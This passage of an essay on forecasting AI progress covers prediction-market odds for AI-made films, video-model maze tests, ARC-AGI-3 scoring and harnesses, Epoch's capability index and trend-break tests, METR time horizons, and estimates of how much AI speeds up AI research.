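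Sora moved the price from about 30% to about 40%, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) recorded. Manifold traders pushed it down to 37% in early April 2025, and it was at 38% a few days after Google announced Veo 3. By April 2026 the Manifold price had fallen to 26%. That seems odd after two years of rapid progress, but a question with a deadline should get less likely as time runs out. A rough correction is to ask what constant yearly chance would produce each price:

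chance per year = 1 − (1 − price)^(1 / years left)

| Date | Price | Years left | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before Sora, February 2024 | About 30% | 4.0 | 9% |
| Just after Sora | About 40% | 4.0 | 12% |
| Early April 2025 | 37% | 2.8 | 15% |
| 24 May 2025, days after Veo 3 | 38% | 2.7 | 16% |
| 18 April 2026 | 26% | 1.8 | 15% |
| 10 June 2026 | 32% | 1.6 | 21% |

If the chance per year had stayed at 12%, the price would have been about 20% in April 2026. So traders had become somewhat more optimistic about the pace of progress even as the price fell. The correction is crude, because a film-making AI is more likely to arrive near the end of the period than at the beginning, but it is better than looking at the price alone.

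Prices should move only when news differs from what traders expected, so the small reaction to Veo 3 doesn't show that it was a small advance. One of the largest holders of "no" shares wrote on Astral Codex Ten that even Sora was roughly what he had expected. He thought its pictures were very good but its consistency was very bad, with characters who changed clothes or sank into the ground. He expected these faults to get far worse in a film with several characters.

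The main question's wording matters more than either release. A companion question on Manifold, *Will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie*, lowers the standard to *The Room*, a famously bad film. It stood at 68% in September 2024, around 30 points above the main question's price in early 2024 and spring 2025. Manifold users also argued about whether a prompt could contain a complete script. The main question's price therefore partly reflects how traders expect Alexander to interpret "high quality" and "a prompt".

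*Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes a hobbyist's attempt to plan and produce a film with language models, which shows how far there was to go in mid-2026. At Gemini Omni Flash's price of 10 cents a second, it puts the cost of generating the finished film at $645, which implies a length of about 108 minutes. Including the discarded footage would raise the cost to $5,146, because the project threw away about seven seconds of video for every second it kept. Omni Flash could make clips of only 4 to 12 seconds and could not extend them.

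General-purpose models may reach the film milestone by a different method. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5.5 making promotional videos by writing code, finding material, adding a voice-over and assembling the result. A person can then change a shot by editing a few lines of code instead of regenerating it. The film question allows any method, so a forecaster who tracked only video generators could miss the system that resolves it.

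### Veo 3 on visual puzzles

Video models can also be tested on tasks with right answers. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Google researchers gave Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, with no further training, and examined the eight-second video it produced. The tasks included tracing the edges of objects, separating objects from the background and solving mazes. The researchers analysed 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored numerically.

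In the maze test, a red circle had to reach a green one without crossing a wall. Given ten tries at a 5 × 5 maze, Veo 3 found a correct path at least once 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Google released the two models within about half a year of each other. The gain in log-odds is 3.1, about as much as the best FrontierMath score rose in 2026.

Allowing ten tries makes both models look more reliable than they are. If the tries are independent and every maze is equally hard, a 78% success rate over ten tries implies an average of only 14% on a single try. The equivalent figure for Veo 2 is 1.5%. If some mazes are much easier than others, the single-try averages would be higher.

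The result is also hard to attribute to the video model alone, because a language model rewrites the user's prompt before Veo generates anything. The researchers acknowledged that the language model probably supplied the solution to some tasks, and they treated the two models as one system. The language model is less likely to have solved the mazes, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro language model generally struggled with mazes presented as images.

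The study gave trackers a score with a fixed maximum and an automatic check, which votes could not provide. However, it compared only two models, so it shows a large gain but not whether that gain broke a trend.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goal of a new game without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, each on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press a few keys or select a cell, and nothing moves between turns. The games use no words or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that build on one another.

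ARC Prize (2026) announces that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The foundation kept only games that met this threshold, so the score does not show that a typical person can finish every game.

The score depends on the number of actions. If a person at the baseline needs h actions to complete a level and the AI needs a, then

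level score = (h / a)²

with a cap for an AI that beats the baseline by a wide margin. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The tester stops a run at five times the human median. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 6.25%, 0 and 0.

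Game score = (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 6.25) / 15 = 11%

It has finished three of five levels but scored only 11%. ARC Prize at first used the second-best human as the baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, with this baseline, an unlucky early choice could put a good score out of reach, however well someone played afterwards.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these later models often identified what an action did but failed to work out the general rule. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, and sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked.

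Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows two results for some models because the software around a model, called a harness, affects how much the model remembers between turns. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

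| Results published in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In July, OpenAI had tripled GPT-5.6's scores by keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The next month, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. After Astra's release, Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) attributed its near-perfect result to the software around it. That is a fair explanation of the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but the rise from 0.5% to 62.7% happened without the adapter.

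A harness designed for particular games is a more serious problem. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The provider adapter is different because it uses features that OpenAI had built for long tasks of any kind.

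ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the result a "step-function change" in ability. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The foundation had wrongly expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games.

Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring. Because the formula squares efficiency, an AI that steadily needs fewer actions will show slow gains at first and large ones later. This resembles the argument about emergent abilities, but the scoring probably explains only a small part of the rise. ARC Prize observed that once the newest models understood a game, they usually played it about as efficiently as people, so most of the gain seems to come from understanding more games.

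Opus 5's 30% baseline suggests that scores had begun to rise before Astra. ARC-AGI-3 was a useful scale for only a very short time, because the earliest results were too close to zero to establish a trend and the adapter scores were close to the maximum less than six months after launch.

Smaller systems have followed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on a public competition leaderboard for a system that ran an open model on one graphics card for nine hours. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code as it played. It was built for this contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from a model with no special preparation.

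### Agents, robots and world models

In June 2026, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* showed a 43% chance that an AI in 2028 could play randomly chosen computer games at human level without practice. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result that September was strong evidence in favour, but not conclusive, because ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and advance only when the player acts, whereas many commercial games require quick reactions and hours of planning.

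Researchers hope robots can practise in generated worlds, where a fall does no damage. DeepMind designed Genie 3 partly to train agents in this way. But a robot trained in a world with faulty physics would learn bad habits, so whether objects respond correctly to its touch matters more than how many minutes the world stays consistent.

For now, language models offer a more measurable sign of progress. On the first version of a robotics test from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75. Artificial Analysis was already adding harder tasks. Scores this high on a new test can rank models, but they don't show how quickly the models reached that level or how well they would perform in an ordinary kitchen.

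Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a world model. The term usually means an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to an action. Sora's supporters took its realistic scenes as a sign that it had one. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* questions this, since predicting what will happen and drawing a convincing picture are different skills. In one Sora demonstration, two pirate ships fight in a cup of coffee. The camera moves until the cup's rim is out of view, and the rim then rises out of the waves.

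Realistic video is weak evidence on this point because most prompts ask for ordinary scenes, which a model can imitate from similar footage. An interactive world is a harder test because users can do something unusual and see whether the result makes sense. In Genie 3's worlds, the results make sense for a few minutes at a time.

Astra built a different kind of world model, writing down each game's objects and rules in its own compact notation and using them to plan its moves. Gary Marcus had argued for years that AI needed explicit models like these. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the system impressive and felt vindicated, but said nobody knew how robust the ability was. He expected it to work best where a computer can check the answer, and to run into many problems on open-ended tasks in the real world.

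ARC Prize accepts part of this. It did not claim that Astra was AGI, and noted that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

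## 2024 to early 2026: reasoning models and statistical tests for a break in trend

Video and generated worlds had no long-running scale, but mathematics and programming did, because many models had scores on overlapping sets of tests going back years. After reasoning models arrived in late 2024, forecasters could therefore test statistically whether the trend had changed. By the end of 2025, two measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, had long enough records for such a test.

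### Why late 2024 was a surprise

For nearly a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, frontier AI capability hardly improved. GPT-4 scored 126.2 on Epoch AI's ECI, and the first model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the largest new models were improving less than their developers had hoped.

Those reports were about progress from training bigger models on more text. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months earlier, and its gains came mainly from reinforcement learning and more reasoning before each answer. The effect was clearest in mathematics. The OTIS Mock AIME imitates a US high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is almost useless. The scores below come from Epoch AI.

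| Model | Released | Type | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 version | Ordinary | 6% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Reasoning | 31% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 version | Ordinary | 23% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Ordinary | 38% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Reasoning | 84% |

The gain in log-odds from GPT-4o to o1 is 3.7, in a little over four months. The gain is 2.2 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is a fairer starting point because it was the better ordinary model. GPT-4.5 came out ten weeks after o1 but scored about half as much on this test and 5 points lower on the ECI. A forecaster who followed only the growth of ordinary models would have missed most of the change.

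Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much extended reasoning can add, because users can turn it on or off. Without it, the model solved 22% of the same problems. Its predecessor had solved 9%, so some of the improvement came from other changes. With up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 47%, and with up to 64,000 it solved 58%. Extended reasoning raised the model's ECI score by 3 points, a gain that took ordinary models about half a year.

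The same data show why single results should be read with caution. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%, but in this set of test runs o1 scores 9% and o3 only 10%. The model version, thinking time and exact problem set can all differ between runs.

The surprise was smaller on a broad index. Ho and colleagues extended the frontier's linear trend from the start of September 2024, which they chose because it was the worst possible time to make such a forecast. The forecast was only slightly too low over the next year. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

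When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many people found it less impressive than GPT-4 had been, and the impression of a slowdown returned. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about 1 unit above GPT-4. They suggest that people noticed the second gain less because many models, including GPT-4o and o3, had come out in between. The estimate for GPT-3 is uncertain because few of the benchmarks have scores for models that old.

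### How the ECI joins different tests

The ECI puts models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. Its formula is the S-curve described earlier, in shorter notation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, C the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope.

Suppose there are two tests, both with a slope of 0.1. An old model took only the easy test and scored 50%, and a new model took only the hard test and also scored 50%. A third model took both, and scored 80% on the easy one and 30% on the hard one. Its results link the other two:

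Easy test: C − D = ln(0.80 / 0.20) / 0.1 = 14 points above the test's difficulty

Hard test: C − D = ln(0.30 / 0.70) / 0.1 = 8 points below the test's difficulty

The hard test is therefore 22 points harder than the easy one. Each of the other models scored 50%, so its capability equals the difficulty of the test it took. This puts the new model 22 points ahead of the old one. The formula predicts that the old model would score about 10% on the hard test.

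Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because so few scores would have connected those models only weakly to the rest of the data. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

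Like an Elo rating, the ECI has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling all the gaps between capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores therefore have no error range, and any other model's range describes its position relative to them.

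The program doesn't use release dates or training compute, so if the frontier rises in a straight line over the years, that is a finding about the models and not a product of the formula. This makes the index suitable for testing whether the line's slope has changed. Its main simplification is describing each model with one number, although Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a picture was taken.

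### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related work. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of about 30.

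Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. Kwa and colleagues measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

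Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β, the steepness of the curve, are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, was four to six times shorter.

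The 50% horizon of o3 was 110 minutes. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, β is 0.86 and the curve gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 22% |

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

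GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, nearly twelve doublings short of 110 minutes. Across all the frontier models, the fitted 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues trusted the doubling rate more than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together but barely change the rate.

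The newest model, o3, was clearly above the long-term trend line. If that trend had still held, a model would have landed that far above it by chance only about six times in a thousand. Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up in 2024, but they had data on only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. Extending the long-term trend put the first AI with a one-month horizon (167 working hours) in about mid-2029, while extending the recent trend made 2027 or even late 2026 plausible.

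### From seven months to three

In January 2026 METR replaced its task set with a suite of 228 tasks, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The new suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models and kept its old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth in a year, version 1.1 |
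|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The old suite already showed a much faster pace from 2024, but the new tasks made the acceleration look stronger. Estimates for two versions of the earlier GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for the later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions steepened the trend line without any change in the models. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and calls the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

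The individual horizons are also much less certain than the doubling times suggest. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. It had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. The doubling times published in January also predate METR's March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements.

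### Epoch's acceleration detector

A forecaster can mistake noise in a chart for a bend in the trend. Ho and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that anyone can repeat as new models come out. It fits two straight line segments to the capabilities of frontier models over time, estimating the breakpoint and both slopes from the data. The later slope is then divided by the earlier one, and a ratio above a threshold, such as 2, counts as an acceleration.

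They first tested the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the true rate of progress. In a typical simulation, several hundred models appeared over ten years, each with scores on a quarter of the 30 benchmarks, and the rate of progress doubled at the start of 2027. The procedure usually detected such a doubling within two to three months under moderate noise.

Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, with a fourfold speed-up detected only slightly sooner than a doubling.

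The weakness was the false alarm rate, which averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of time the data covered.

A 38% false-alarm rate means that the procedure gives an alert in 38% of periods without a real acceleration. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose 10 of 100 periods contain a real doubling and the procedure catches nine of them. It also gives an alert in 38% of the other 90 periods, which is 34 false alarms. Only 9 of the 43 alerts, or 21%, are real.

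| Chance of a doubling before the alert | After an alert, 14% false alarms | After an alert, 38% false alarms | After an alert, 54% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
| 30% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| 50% | 87% | 70% | 63% |

Someone who receives an alert should therefore roughly double a low estimate of the chance of a real doubling and look for other evidence. On the same assumptions, the absence of an alert is more informative. It lowers a 10% chance to about 2%, because the procedure would probably have caught a real doubling. Running the test every month also makes a false alarm more likely than the rate for a single run suggests.

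### The break of April 2024

On the real scores, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024 (the caption of their chart says March). The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio is 1.95, just below their threshold of 2, so their method would not have flagged the best-known acceleration in the data. A difference of 0.05 is meaningless with data this noisy, which is a good reason to report the ratio as well as whether it passed the threshold. When they added the sparse results from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

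Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the ECI with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. It tested 5,000 possible break dates and chose the one that left the smallest errors. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two lines. One of them, the Bayesian information criterion, implied that the data were 5.7 times as likely under two lines as under one. This is moderate evidence, which would raise a forecaster's probability of a break from 50% to 85%.

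To see how much the result depended on individual models, Epoch AI randomly resampled the data set many times and repeated the fit each time. In the middle 90% of results, the speed-up ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold and the break date ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did so in any particular month. For METR's time horizons, the same method gave a break in October 2024, with a 40% speed-up.

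### Eight curves on four metrics

A two-line fit will return a break date even if progress has curved upwards smoothly. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared a wider range of curves. In the table, y is the score, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and rate |
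| Line with an optional break | One line, or two segments | The rate changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | The rate rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The rate keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Progress becomes infinite at a finite date |

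Epoch AI fitted these to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and another index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data. If the logarithm of the time horizon grows exponentially, the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their average error in predicting models released in the six months after the data used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one more model, refitted the curves and made new predictions, repeating this until the end of the data. A flexible curve that only follows the quirks of past data does badly on this test.

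Separating reasoning models from ordinary models did best overall on the first three metrics. Reasoning models were a step above ordinary models and improved roughly two to three times as fast. This result held whether Epoch AI used only record-setting models, all the main releases from three large companies, or daily values, which keep a burst of releases from counting as faster progress.

Epoch AI checked how stable the rankings were by dropping single models or short stretches of data, and on each metric several curves with a rising rate came close to the best. These curves all include a speed-up in progress, but their forecasts differ greatly. A straight line for reasoning models implies steady progress from now on, whereas an exponential implies that the pace will keep increasing.

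The reasoning split also relied partly on hindsight, because Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups after reasoning models were known to be better. In mid-2024 a forecaster had no second group to fit a trend line to, so no version of this test shows that the split could have predicted o1.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML V2 scores best. One possible reason is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. But only about a year of WeirdML scores predate reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change.

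The exception matters because the other three metrics focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that tasks without an easy check may not have sped up as much. A forecaster can apply these results to coding agents with some confidence, but they are weak evidence about work such as management or legal advice.

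### The jump and the new slope

Epoch AI updated its two trend lines in September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. Readers can use the published lines to separate the jump from the acceleration.

| Date | Ordinary trend | Reasoning trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
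| 12 September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 |
| 27 February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 8.3 |
| 9 June 2026 | 143.7 (extended) | 162.0 | 18.2 |

The first gap is the jump, equal to about nine months of progress at the ordinary models' rate. By June 2026 the gap had grown to nearly three years of progress at that rate, and about three-quarters of it came from the steeper slope. A forecaster who noticed the jump in September 2024 and raised the old line by 4.7 points, but kept its slope, would still have been 13.5 points too low by June 2026.

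The trend line for reasoning models reaches 170 when extended to 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI's 90% band for the next record-setting model runs from 166 to 176.

### Why the fitted break comes before o1

The April 2024 break is five months earlier than o1-preview, which came out on 12 September. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90% range, 19 August, is before that release. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the effect seems to have come before its cause.

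The method probably explains part of this. When Epoch AI fitted two segments to the ECI, it required them to meet at the breakpoint, so the fit could show a change of slope but not a jump. If the true history was the one in the table above, with a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024 and a change of slope from 6.4 to 14.2 points a year, two segments that must meet could reach the higher level only by starting to climb early. The later trend line, extended backwards, crosses the earlier one 4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years before the jump, in early February 2024. This calculation is rough, since a real fit would also adjust the slopes, but it shows that the method should find a break around spring 2024 even if nothing changed until o1. The range of dates has the same bias because it comes from the same kind of fit.

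Some evidence also suggests a real change before o1. In the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the best score by an ordinary model rose only 1.4 points. In the next eleven months, up to GPT-4.5, it rose 10 points. Several models in that faster rise, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out before o1-preview or within a few weeks of it.

GPT-4 may make this look more dramatic than it was. In the data that Epoch AI used for the April break, GPT-4 was 7 points ahead of GPT-3.5, released a year earlier. After a leap like that, a slow year while other companies catch up is unsurprising. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average gain was 6 points a year, the same as the long-run rate for ordinary models. GPT-4's score also has a 90% range of more than 9 points, so the flat year could be partly due to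 measurement error.

If ordinary models did start improving faster in early 2024, the leading explanation is reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Developers could have used it before they released models that reason at length. Some observers suspected they had, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for an ordinary model, but companies rarely publish enough about their training to confirm or rule it out. An older form of reinforcement learning, based on people's ratings of answers, is an unlikely explanation because OpenAI was already using it for InstructGPT in early 2022.

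Epoch AI does not try to pick a single cause. Within a few months, developers began spending more computation on each answer, did more reinforcement learning after the initial training, and released models that write out their reasoning. These changes usually came together in the same models. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results with and without extended reasoning isolates the effect of one change, but only for one model and mostly on mathematics.

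The cause of the faster pace affects how long it should last. Reinforcement learning began as a very small part of training budgets, so developers could multiply it many times at little extra cost. Some analysts expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of those budgets and further increases became expensive. By late 2026 attention had moved to a possible second acceleration on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. Epoch AI's public scores up to June 2026 show neither a slowdown nor a second acceleration. The frontier gained about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

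## April to November 2026: is AI research speeding itself up?

In spring 2026 forecasters began to argue about a second acceleration. AI probably contributed little to the first, in 2024, because coding agents were still weak. By 2026 these agents were writing much of the code at Anthropic, so another acceleration could mean that AI had started to speed up its own development. Progress could then keep getting faster, since each better model would help build the next.

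### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The model was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic did not release it to the public.

Anthropic tracks its models on the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models to Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's chart, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Earlier models had gained a little under 16 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gain should have taken about six months. If this was a one-off jump, it added about four months of progress at once.

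Anthropic also estimated how much the trend had steepened, and got very different answers depending on where it put the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Time until Mythos Preview | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.4 months | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Both new lines climb about 11 points by the date of Mythos Preview. The second is much steeper mainly because it rises over less than half the time. Putting the breakpoint just before an unusually high score nearly always makes progress look dramatic, and only one model was far above the old line. Anthropic said it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

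Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was back on the earlier trend line. This was weak evidence against an acceleration, because Anthropic must have developed the two models at around the same time. Mythos Preview was also probably larger. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times the size.

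METR's time horizons could not answer the question either. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Todd puts Opus 4.6 at 14 hours, and if time horizons doubled every three months, the next model should have reached about 22 hours. A lower bound of 16 hours is compatible with slower progress, the same progress or a large jump. METR's longest task took people about 30 hours, so its tests had limited ability to measure longer time horizons.

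Todd considered four explanations that spring. First, the score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow period. Second, the company might have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount that it could not keep repeating. Third, AI might have been learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster progress should continue. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two most plausible but could not rule out the others.

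Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advance and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI. It kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check the conclusion.

There was also some doubt about whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the industry. When outsiders converted its AECI score to Epoch AI's scale, it was roughly on the existing trend, so the model may have been a jump for Anthropic but ordinary progress for the field. Todd adds that the converted score was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

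### From researcher uplift to faster progress

Uplift is how much more productive people become when they use AI. The feedback argument is that researchers with more uplift find improvements sooner, and those improvements produce better AI, which increases uplift further.

Compute can limit this loop. An AI might write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of two days, but if the experiment needs a week on thousands of chips, the researchers get their answer only a little sooner. Doubling researchers' output should therefore less than double the rate of progress.

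It is already difficult to measure how much more productive AI makes people. In April, 130 Anthropic employees answered an informal Slack poll, and on average (the geometric mean) they said Mythos Preview made them four times as productive as they would be without AI. Such answers are unreliable. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the true figure for Anthropic in spring 2026 was about 1.6 times.

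Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's time-horizon study, tried a different kind of evidence. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used a standard economic formula to convert this into research output:

researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. The formula assumes that AI helps only with code.

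It also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments. Kwa tested this assumption and found an uplift between 2.75 and 3.1 whether code is a poor substitute for other work or a very good one. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets easier, so they must code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If it is a very good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding and need to be only about four times as fast. Code must be a substitute to some degree, because otherwise faster coding would at most have doubled the amount of code.

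The estimate's weakest assumption is that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as an older one. AI may need more lines to do the same job, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write. Adjusting for wordier code and smaller gains on the most important code lowers the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagreed with the analysis.

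The next step is to convert researcher uplift into faster AI progress. Kwa cites a formula from Greenblatt:

R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (compute speed-up)^0.45

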